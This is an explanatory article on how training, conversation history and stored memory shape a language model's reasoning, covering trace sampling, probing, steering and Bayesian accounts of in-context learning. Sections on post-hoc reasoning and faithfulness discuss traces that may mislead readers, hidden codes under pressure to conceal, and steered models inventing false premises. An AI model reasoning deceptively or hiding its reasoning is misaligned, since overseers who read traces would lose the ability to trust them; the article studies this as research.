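# How Pretraining, Conversation and Memory Shape a Language Model's Reasoning Before It Begins

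## What a language model brings to a question before it reasons

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes, including the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that many recent models generate between a question and the final answer.

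Before a language model writes the first token of a reasoning trace, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the conversation so far and any notes from earlier sessions have already made some lines of reasoning much more likely than others. This dependence of the next text on the weights and all the text before it is called conditioning. Researchers disagree about how much of the final answer conditioning determines and how far the reasoning that follows can still change the outcome.

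*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the loop to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, their memory resets to what it was when they walked in. In each interval they can read the board and add one word, so they have to write down whatever they want to keep. Similarly, only the tokens pass from one run of the network to the next. Real systems also cache intermediate results to save time, but the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. In this analogy, the weights are the person just after a reset, who is the same every time, and the prompt is what is on the board at the start.

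### How training sets the starting probabilities

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as on an exam paper, because its training data contains both. It can often write worked solutions too, because people have published many of them. A base model therefore already assigns different probabilities to different ways of starting on a problem.

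Later training changes those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. The next two methods differ in how responses are judged, as *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) points out. Preference tuning favours responses that a learned standard of taste rates higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on the final answer. The model samples several solutions, the program checks them, and training makes the ones that passed more likely.

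Few developers publish the whole training sequence. The Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models, releasing the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion more that emphasise mathematics, code and question answering, then training on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the 32-billion-weight version, and later training took about nine.

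The length of a training stage is a poor guide to its influence, though. The Olmo team used one base model to make both Olmo 3 Think, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. A comparatively short stage determined whether the model would write a trace. The stages also overlap in content, because the midtraining data included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later stages. A base model may therefore have already trained on plenty of reasoning traces, so comparing it with its reinforcement-trained descendant is weaker evidence about the effect of raw web text than the label "base model" suggests. The team also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to produce a variant that others could use to study how the earlier data affect the result.

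### The sum over reasoning traces

The probability that a model gives a particular answer has an exact expression. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write it as a sum over every trace the model could produce. In words:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, trace)

The sum runs over all possible traces, and the vertical bar means "given". Each trace contributes the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability that the model then gives this answer. The formula has no separate symbol for the weights, but every probability in it depends on them. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

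This total can differ from the probability the same model gives the answer when it responds without a trace, so *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two. It also restates the sum as the average probability the model gives the answer after writing each of many traces.

In practice, the distribution of a model's reasoning traces can only be estimated by averaging over samples, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible traces of a thousand tokens. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is therefore a weak basis for claims about how a model reasons, and they estimate the distribution by running the model repeatedly from the same point. In one experiment, they had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to invite a job applicant to interview. They ran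 it 100 times on each prompt and kept eight prompts on which the answer varied. Across those eight, the answer was yes 46% of the time on average. Someone reading a single trace from one of these prompts would see reasons leading to a decision, but no sign that another run might well have gone the other way.

With 100 runs, an estimated rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points from sampling noise alone, so an experiment of that size can detect a large effect of the prompt but not a small one.

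### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has two methods for a certain kind of problem. One is sound and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The other is more familiar from the training data, but it is right only 30% of the time on this kind of problem. Given only the question, the model starts with the sound method 20% of the time and the familiar one 80% of the time.

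Now suppose that adding a sentence to the prompt multiplies the odds of the sound method by four. The odds were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1:4, and they become 1:1, so each method now has probability 0.5.

| | Bare question | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Right by the sound method | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Right by the familiar method | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Right overall | 42% | 60% |

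Accuracy rises by 18 points although the model has become no better at either method. All of the gain comes from the first factor in the sum, the chance of writing one kind of trace and not the other. Changing this chance alone cannot raise accuracy above 90%, however strongly the prompt favours the sound method, or lower it below 30%, however strongly the prompt favours the familiar one.

No one could tell from the two accuracy figures alone what had happened. The model would also reach 60% if it still chose the sound method a fifth of the time but its success rate with the familiar one rose from 30% to 52.5%, which would be a change in skill. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to sort the traces by method and measure accuracy within each group, and few benchmark scores come with that breakdown. A real prompt can change both the choice of method and the success rate with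 each method, since both factors in each term of the sum depend on the prompt. Real traces are also messier, and a model may switch methods halfway through.

In the same example, the sound method's prior probability, before anyone checks the answer, is 0.2. If the bare question produces a right answer, the posterior probability that it came from the sound method is 0.18 divided by 0.42, or about 43%. Zhou and colleagues base a training method on the same step. They give more weight to traces that are more likely to end in a correct answer, and they train a helper model, which receives the correct answer as a hint, to write such traces.

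A model that picks the sound method only a fifth of the time, as in the example, will pick it at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. An ability can therefore show up under repeated sampling even when the probability of success on a single attempt is low. The measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, is meant to measure this.

### Weights, conversation and stored memory

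Training, the conversation and stored memory all condition how a language model reasons about a new question. Training fixes the weights before the user arrives, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so everyone using the same version of a model gets the same weights. In the sum over traces, the weights set the rule that turns any text into probabilities, and the conversation and stored memory mostly supply the text.

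A language model can use the earlier turns of a conversation only if their text is supplied to it again for each reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers working with its Claude models, explains that the service is stateless, so a program normally sends the full history with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets the service keep the history for a few minutes and accept only the new messages, but the model still depends on the full text. The guide also notes that developers can write the earlier replies in the history themselves. For some models, they can even write the opening of the next reply. In the guide's example, the program supplies "The answer is (" after a multiple-choice question, and the model adds a single letter. Experimenters rely on this freedom to change one earlier turn, hold the rest constant and compare what follows.

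Stored memory is information that a system saves from earlier sessions and puts back into a new one. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the aim as letting future conversations "start from shared context rather than from scratch". The information usually takes the form of text. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, much as it does with custom instructions, the standing preferences that a user writes once. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves its memories as topics that the user can open and edit. When Claude searches old chats, the search appears in the current chat as a call to an outside tool.

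A remembered note reaches the model as text in the prompt, just as the conversation does. If the user typed the same words in the same place, the network would receive the same tokens and compute the same probabilities. Memory differs from conversation in that software or the model itself determines what to save, how to word it and when to add it to the prompt. This often happens weeks after the remark that prompted the note, and the user may not have that remark in mind when asking the new question.

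Memory usually comes back to the model as text, but some systems use other forms. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes external stores, from which a system retrieves records into the active context, from memory held inside the model in cached activations, small add-on modules or edited weights. *NextMem* (2026) describes another design, which compresses text into a short series of vectors and feeds them to the model in place of words. Memory held in edited weights is counted here as part of training. External memory is easier to inspect and delete, which Han and colleagues count among its advantages.

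### What "before reasoning" means

"Before deliberation" here means before the first token of the reasoning trace, not before any computation. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the two phases in which a model runs. During prefill, the network processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, and during decoding it produces the output one token at a time, with each new token drawing on everything before it. The model writes the trace during decoding, so when the trace starts, the network has already passed the question, the earlier turns and any remembered notes through all of its layers.

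Each token's representation draws on the tokens before it, so the last token's representation can reflect the whole prompt. *IntroLM* (2026) makes this point but also reports that a simple classifier on that token was mediocre at judging a prompt's complexity, because training shapes these representations for producing text rather than for classification. A representation can therefore contain information that a simple classifier has trouble extracting.

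In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) study answers that a model settles on before it writes any reasoning, which they call pre-committed. They take their measurement at the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:". Finding a pre-committed answer requires tools that reach inside the network or interrupt it.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer as it makes a prediction. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. Cox and colleagues use a simple probe. They average the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", subtract the average for "no", and check how closely the activations for a new question align with the difference. A successful probe shows that the activations contain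 the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Activation steering addresses that second question. The researcher adds a chosen vector, such as the probe's, to the activations while the model writes, and checks whether the answer changes. Any large enough vector can disrupt a model's output, so Cox and colleagues repeat the test with random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's. Probing and steering both require access to the network's internals, so outside researchers can use them only on models with public weights. Some of these models are large. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights.

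Forced answering works on the text instead. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut a trace off after a given sentence, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, add the opening words of an answer and record how the model completes it. They repeat this after every sentence to find when the model's answer last changed. The first answer is given before any reasoning, so it reflects the no-trace probability and not the sum over traces. If it differs from the model's usual final answer, that suggests writing the trace affected the answer.

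## Three views of how much the starting conditions decide

Researchers agree that the starting conditions fix the probability of every possible trace and answer. Two 50-digit numbers fix their product in a similar way, but someone still has to multiply them to find it. Researchers disagree about which answers the network has in effect reached before the trace begins and which ones it still has to work out.

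### The early-decision view

On the early-decision view, the starting conditions largely settle the outcome, and the reasoning trace mostly carries out or justifies a choice the model has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied when models decide whether to call an outside tool, mainly in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They argue that these models often encode the choice before the first token of reasoning, and that part of the trace may only look like deliberation.

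The case for this view starts from the fact that the computation during prefill is enough to answer many questions. A model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to say which sport has free throws, for example, and if it does so anyway, that reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that on easy questions, a single earlier computation likely produces both the trace and the answer.

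Datta and colleagues found that when a model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, its answer often stops changing long before it finishes writing. They describe the remaining text as explanation after the decision. This is weaker evidence for the influence of starting conditions than it first appears, because an answer that stops changing halfway through a trace may still have depended on the first half.

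In a milder version of the view, the starting conditions decide how the model approaches a problem but not its answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares going straight through a problem with stopping to check and revise. It describes the choice between these two styles as a fork in the road that largely determines both the trace and the result. The models it tested often chose badly, rechecking factual answers when this did harm and going straight through altered arithmetic problems when checking would have helped. Even if a model does all its real work in the trace, its success or failure could therefore depend mostly on which style of reasoning it started with.

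### The computation view

The computation view holds that reasoning tokens do work that a single run of the network cannot, so the answer to a hard problem does not exist anywhere until the model has worked it out. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits information to that many sequential steps in one run. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel but does not add sequential steps. Writing a token and reading it back adds steps by starting another run.

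*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into theorems. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on it. It calls a task serial if the ceiling stays below 100% however long the inputs get. In one task, the model must follow a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and name its final orientation. This is easy for anyone who writes down the orientation after each rotation, but according to the paper, a fixed-depth computation can do no better than guess once the list is long enough.

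They prove three results that hold for every transformer, however a developer trained it:

- If an experimenter replaces the trace with text that does not depend on its content, such as a row of dots, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- A fixed-depth computation cannot imitate the traces of a model that beats the ceiling. If the model beats it by 30 percentage points, the imitation's distribution of traces must differ from the real one by at least 0.3, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.
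- Once the trace is complete, one more run is enough to read the answer from it, so all the serial work takes place in the trace.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) shows that for three problems that are hard for models without reasoning, the length of the reasoning trace must grow at least in proportion to the input. This result holds within a formal model of how much information a network can pass along.

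These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but they do not give the length at which a particular model will fail. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that length for a related theorem. For a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the theorem guarantees failure only when the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10^34 digits. Kurtulush therefore uses the theorem as motivation to look for the same pattern at ordinary lengths, and finds it in three open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Written steps help these models greatly with mathematics but very little with multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall. Kurtulush and colleagues also found that very small transformers that wrote no reasoning trace broke down on sequences of fewer than a hundred steps, and that adding layers postponed the failure.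 The practical case for the computation view therefore depends more on experiments like these than on the proofs.

### Tokens as working state

None of the theorems requires the trace to make sense to a human reader. Levy and colleagues, who proposed the whiteboard analogy, argue that people should treat reasoning tokens as state, meaning the information a computation needs to continue. State only has to be useful for what comes next, so it doesn't have to describe what has already happened, as a log does.

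Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, the program multiplies the list so far by the same list in reverse, term by term, and adds the results: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. It needs every earlier number to do this, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it reached 42, because the list doesn't include the rule.

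Levy and colleagues use variations on this program to show two ways a reader can go wrong. The text can be incomplete, as when a program computes two numbers in each step and writes down only the second. It can also be misleading, as when a program adds ten to everything it writes and subtracts ten whenever it reads. The program would work just as well, but its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and anyone who took those numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them. Similarly, a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might play a different role in the computation from the one its English meaning suggests.

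This shows only that the words could mislead. Levy and colleagues themselves say that pretraining on human text may bias models towards using words in their ordinary sense, because a private code would go against the training data. nostalgebraist goes further and expects hidden codes only where training gives a model a strong incentive to conceal its reasoning. Levy and colleagues still see a tension in using the same tokens both to drive a computation and to describe it, because the state most useful for the computation may be hard to read.

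### The inference view

On the inference view, a model behaves as if it were inferring which task it faces, with training as the prior and the prompt as the evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, set out an early version. A later one, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), compares two concepts that might govern a model's behaviour, such as two personalities, and writes:

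log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the prompt under one concept divided by its probability under the other. Without the logarithms, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by this factor. In the invented example of a sound method and a familiar one, the added sentence had a Bayes factor of four.

In this view, how much the starting conditions decide is a matter of degree. If the prior odds against a method are 4 to 1, one sentence that multiplies the odds in its favor by four makes them even. If they are 1,000 to 1, it takes five such sentences, provided that each adds independent evidence. The equation covers both prompting and activation steering. Examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering strengthens or weakens a concept by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

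The weak point is the prior, which nobody can look up in a real model, as *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges. In artificial settings, researchers choose the prior and can check a model against the correct posterior. For an ordinary pretrained model, they can only read an apparent belief from the activations and see whether it moves towards a persona as the prompt adds statements that fit it. Such movement is some support, but researchers who can choose the prior afterwards can make the equation fit almost any behaviour.

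### Which claims are compatible

The early-decision and computation views conflict only in their extreme forms. The theorems of He and colleagues allow for early answers on any task that one run can handle. Cox and colleagues present evidence for pre-committed answers, but conclude that on logical deduction their models worked out the answer during the trace. Boppana and colleagues report a similar split between easy recall questions and hard ones with several steps in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Which questions are easy also depends on the model, since a larger one may immediately answer a question that a smaller one has to work through.

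The inference view is compatible with either of the other two because it concerns which task the model infers, not where it computes the answer. During prefill, a model might in effect identify a problem as competition geometry but not reach an answer until the fortieth line of its trace. On a trivia question, it might identify both the task and the answer during prefill.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026), a position paper, divides the field differently. Reasoning might take place mainly in the changing activations or mainly in the visible text, or it might depend on the amount of sequential computation more than on either. Wang favours the activations as a working assumption. That does not settle when the model reaches its answer, because the activations keep changing for as long as it writes. It does matter for the computation view, whose supporters have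 to say whether the tokens contribute anything beyond extra steps. He et al. argue that on serial tasks the tokens must contribute more, since dots add width to the computation but no depth. Their proof concerns which tokens the model writes, though, and leaves open whether the English meaning of those tokens contributes to the reasoning.

### When answering from a prior belief is desirable

Cox and colleagues call reasoning that follows a decision post-hoc reasoning. nostalgebraist argues that it can be what a user would want, even though it sounds like a defect. The argument is a criticism of experiments in which researchers insert errors into a model's trace and count the model as unfaithful if its answer does not follow from the altered text.

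In nostalgebraist's thought experiment, an experimenter asks someone which language most Parisians speak, then uses a machine to take control of the person's voice. The person hears themselves explain that Paris is in France, where everyone speaks Italian, and regains control only for the last word of the conclusion. They can say "Italian", which fits the explanation but is false, or "French", which is true but which the experimenter would mark as unfaithful. A model with a faulty reasoning trace inserted is in much the same position, and a model trained to be honest and helpful should arguably give the true answer. On this account, larger models may do worse on such tests simply because more of the questions are easy for them.

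Cox and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning may be useful when the prior belief is correct, but when they steered small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models towards wrong answers, the models sometimes invented false premises to support them. A misleading reasoning trace also usually changed the models' answers to questions about anachronisms, even though they could mostly answer these questions without a reasoning trace.

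The thought experiment shows that ignoring a bad trace is not a fault in itself. But it is less reassuring for someone who reads traces to check a model's reasons, because a fluent defence of a correct belief can look just like a fluent defence of a wrong one. A trace may also leave out a hint that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this omission alone does not make the trace unfaithful, because any short account of a computation is incomplete.

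### Where the views part

The views disagree most directly about how often a model has its answer before it starts to write. If the early-decision view is right about most questions, a model made to answer before reasoning should usually give the same answer as it does after reasoning, even on fairly hard problems. On the computation view, the two answers should match less often as problems require more steps that depend on one another.

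Researchers also interpret the same measurement differently. When a probe can read the upcoming answer from the model's activations, supporters of the early-decision view tend to conclude that the model has decided. Wang treats this as evidence only about timing, unless a successful intervention supports it. The answer the probe reads could also be a provisional best guess that may still change during the reasoning trace.

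Researchers also disagree about the effect of later training. If reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of traces that the base model could already write, then pretraining decides more than a reasoning model's scores suggest. In the inference view, such training would mainly change the prior odds. The theorems by He and colleagues do not settle this, because they limit what any model can do without its trace but leave open whether training can add something new to the trace.

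On all three views, context and stored memory can help or distort a model's reasoning, but for different reasons. A remembered note might supply an intermediate result and save the model some work, or it might contain an error that becomes input to every later step. The model might treat an irrelevant note as evidence about the task. The note might also determine the answer before the model has written any step in which it could question the note.

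Whether reasoning can correct a bad start depends on what the trace does. If the model has already settled on an answer, a longer trace may only justify that answer at greater length. If the model works out its answer in the trace, a single check can change its state and everything after it. The inference view suggests a reason for caution even then. The model conditions on its own sentences, so each sentence it writes in favour of a wrong first guess could add apparent support for that guess without adding any evidence.

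## Prompts as evidence about a hidden task: the Bayesian account

A base model is trained only to continue documents, yet it can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. Lists like this are rare in ordinary text, so it isn't obvious why training on it would produce this ability.

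Their explanation is that documents follow consistent patterns. In their model of pretraining text, each document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs what tends to follow what: a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. If several concepts are still possible, the best prediction averages over them, weighting each by its posterior probability:

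P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(concept | prompt) × P(next word | prompt, concept)

This has the same form as the sum over reasoning traces, but a concept, unlike the text of a trace, is a theoretical quantity that nobody observes directly.

The prior odds between two concepts depend on how common each was in pretraining, and each example in the prompt then shifts those odds. Suppose each example is half as probable under a rival concept as under the right one. After ten examples, the rival's odds against the right concept have fallen by a factor of 1,024, so the rival barely affects the prediction unless its prior odds were extremely high. The model then behaves as if it had learned the task, although its weights have not changed.

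A list of examples, however, is odd text under every concept. In a biography, the word after "German" is usually an occupation, not another person's name. Each join between examples therefore adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, if the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the training data included the concept behind the prompt.

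### A synthetic test

Real pretraining data is too messy to isolate the features that produce this ability, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC. They defined five concepts, each a set of probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another, and generated 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on these documents and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

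Extra examples in the prompt no longer helped when all the training documents came from a single concept. They also failed to help when the researchers trained a transformer on random transitions, although this data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. A transformer trained on the original five concepts could not learn from prompts based on five new ones.

In GINC, a model can use a prompt to identify a task that pretraining covered, but not to learn a new one. The same limit may not apply to large models, whose training data contains far more than five patterns. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unfamiliar concepts by recombining familiar parts.

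Other results fall outside the theory, which describes the data and not the network. A 16-layer transformer reached 85% accuracy and a 12-layer one reached 81%, even though both predicted held-out pretraining text equally well. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10% to 40%.

### How evidence adds up

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, applies the same idea to ordinary pretrained models. Its full equation predicts how strongly a model will favour a target concept over the alternative:

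log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples in the prompt (all consistent with the target) and m is the strength of any activation steering. The researchers estimate b, γ, α and a from the model's behaviour. A log-odds value L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L), which rises along an S-shaped curve as L increases.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier experiments found that each additional example improves a model's predictions less than the one before, following a power law, so the equation raises N to a power below one. With α = 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, so sixteen examples count twice as much as four.

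The steering term depends on the assumption that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the prior because neither its effect nor the prior odds depend on the prompt. This is an interpretation, since adding any other constant to the log odds would have the same effect.

Suppose a model initially assigns a task a probability of 1%, which gives natural log odds of about −4.6, and each example adds 0.5 to the log odds. This simplifies the fitted rule, in which later examples add less.

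| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the task | With the prior log odds raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 17% |
| 4 | 7% | 36% |
| 6 | 17% | 60% |
| 8 | 36% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 92% |

The probability passes one half at the tenth example. Raising the prior log odds by 2 has the same effect as adding four examples, so the probability then passes one half at the sixth. Each example contributes the same amount of evidence, but the first two together raise the probability by less than two percentage points, while the ninth and tenth raise it by 24. An experimenter who stopped at four examples might wrongly conclude that they had no effect on the model.

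The prior matters more under the sublinear rule. If the evidence were 0.5 times the square root of N, the probability would not pass one half until the 85th example. The same shift of 2 would move that point to the 27th example, which is 58 examples earlier instead of four.

### How well the equation predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on five personas, including one that believes life has no meaning. The prompt contained between 0 and 128 exchanges in which the assistant said, in character, whether it would make a given statement. The researchers then asked about a new statement and recorded the probability of the in-character answer. They repeated this with 33 steering strengths, using 100 random prompts for each combination of strength and prompt length.

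They fitted the equation to the average results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 across the five personas. As expected, the probability followed an S-shaped curve as evidence accumulated, and steering moved the curve left or right. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, though the larger Llama model took on the personas after only a few examples.

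The team also used a task in which the prompt contradicts the ordinary meaning of words. The model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples use shuffled labels, so a sentence about rising profits might be labelled "negative". Pretraining makes the usual meanings more likely, while each example is evidence for the shuffled ones. The model did adopt the new labels, though it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. The held-out correlation was 0.96.

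The equation predicted averages for a task whose curve the researchers had already partly measured, so these results do not show that it could predict the response to a new task. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to express. Under very strong steering, the pattern no longer held and the answers moved towards chance.

### Bad examples and pretrained habits

The S-shaped curve may explain a puzzling result about chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example in the prompt includes a worked solution. Several earlier studies found that errors in these solutions did little harm. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of examples matters, based on experiments with open models of 8 to 32 billion weights.

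They corrupted some examples by putting a wrong answer after correct reasoning, and others by putting faulty reasoning, such as plus signs in place of minus signs, before the right answer. With four or five examples, both kinds gave about the same accuracy as correct ones. With 40, either kind roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a set of questions about dates.

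The results differed on a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. A wrong answer on this task is always the opposite of the right one, so the corrupted examples consistently support a different task, which is to work out the answer and then reverse it. Accuracy fell most sharply here, and the models systematically gave reversed answers. Faulty reasoning followed by correct answers lowered accuracy only slightly.

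The Bayesian account explains the reversed answers well, since 40 consistent examples can outweigh a strong prior. It explains the mathematics results less well, because the false answers were random numbers, which support no particular rule, and it is unclear which concept the model would infer from them. The model might infer that it is continuing an unreliable document, but Yang and colleagues did not test this or fit the belief equation to their data. Errors in a model's own earlier replies might accumulate in a similar way.

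The question itself is also evidence about the task. When Yang and colleagues put worked examples from unrelated tasks, such as questions about sport, before a mathematics problem, the models still reasoned mathematically, but they copied the examples' style, using more connecting words such as "so" and "then". Examples can therefore clearly affect how a model sets out its solution while having little effect on which problem it tries to solve.

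### Going over the same evidence again

A model that writes a reasoning trace can return to the evidence in its prompt many times. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) works out when this helps in a case simple enough to solve mathematically. The hidden task is a list of weights, such as how much each feature of a house adds to its price, and each example in the prompt gives the features and price of one house. During pretraining on many such tasks, the network learns a rule for improving an estimate of the weights. At test time it repeatedly applies the rule and adds the new estimate to the prompt, so each estimate stands in for a step of reasoning.

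The error after t steps has a simple form:

error after t steps = Kᵗ × initial error

K is a matrix that combines the learned rule with the examples in the prompt. If K shrinks errors in every direction, repeating the step removes them. If K enlarges errors in some direction, enough repetition will make the estimate worse, even if the first few steps improved it.

Which of these happens depends on the diversity of the pretraining tasks. With noise-free training data and a prompt that has twice as many examples as unknown weights, the theory predicts a threshold of 3.5 training tasks per unknown weight. Below the threshold, the error falls at first and then rises, so there is a best number of steps. That number grows as diversity approaches the threshold, and near the threshold it roughly doubles each time the remaining gap halves. Above the threshold, further steps keep reducing the error,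 and more examples make it fall faster.

Even a well-trained rule cannot make up for missing information. If the prompt has fewer examples than there are unknown weights, the error levels off above zero no matter how many steps the network takes.

Takanami and Pehlevan found the same broad pattern in small networks with softmax attention, the kind used in most transformers, though the error fell more gradually. The theory deals with lists of numbers, so it doesn't directly describe reasoning in language. But it gives a precise case in which longer reasoning makes the result worse because pretraining was too narrow, even though the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

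### Testing for exact Bayesian inference

An exact Bayesian reasoner would gain nothing from going over the same evidence twice, because Bayes' rule extracts everything relevant the first time. This suggests a test that does not require knowing a model's prior. If someone's belief tomorrow will average 80% across everything they might learn by then, it should already be 80% today. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale. Exact Bayesian beliefs have this property under any prior, so researchers cannot explain a failed test by assuming a different prior.

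Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten and that every possible bias was equally likely beforehand. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3. If we imagine that flip landing heads, the probability of heads on the flip after it rises to 9/13, and if we imagine tails, it falls to 8/13. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 2/3. An imagined flip contains no information about the coin, so it should not change the prediction on average.

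*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) ran this kind of test on models including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model saw 50 coin flips and then generated more, each based on those before it. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor; GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, models fell outside that range more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed it on short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

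They acknowledge that the long sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Their clearest evidence is therefore the failures on shorter sequences. The instruction-tuned GPT models, which were trained to follow requests, also did worse on the coin test than the largest GPT-3 model, so later training may disturb a consistency that pretraining partly provides.

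Two later papers found that the violations can be temporary. *Position* (2025) examined networks trained to make Bayesian predictions, and even these became slightly too certain over the first few generated data points before stabilising. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous list. On a commonsense question, its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the list with five answers the model had given separately removed most of the drift.

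But this kind of stability is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning. A program that repeated one of its earlier answers at random would satisfy the martingale property without doing any inference about the question. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the property. They also suggest that the model's answers stabilize because it conditions on its own recent answers.

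The same test can apply to a reasoning trace. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) compared the beliefs a model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning. They then fitted a line that uses the starting belief to predict how much the belief changes. For an exact Bayesian, the slope should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, the change in a belief that starts at 80% would be, on average, six points higher than the change in one that starts at 20%. They used forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Across models including GPT-4o and Llama 4, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On questions with known answers, a steeper slope was associated with less accurate forecasts.

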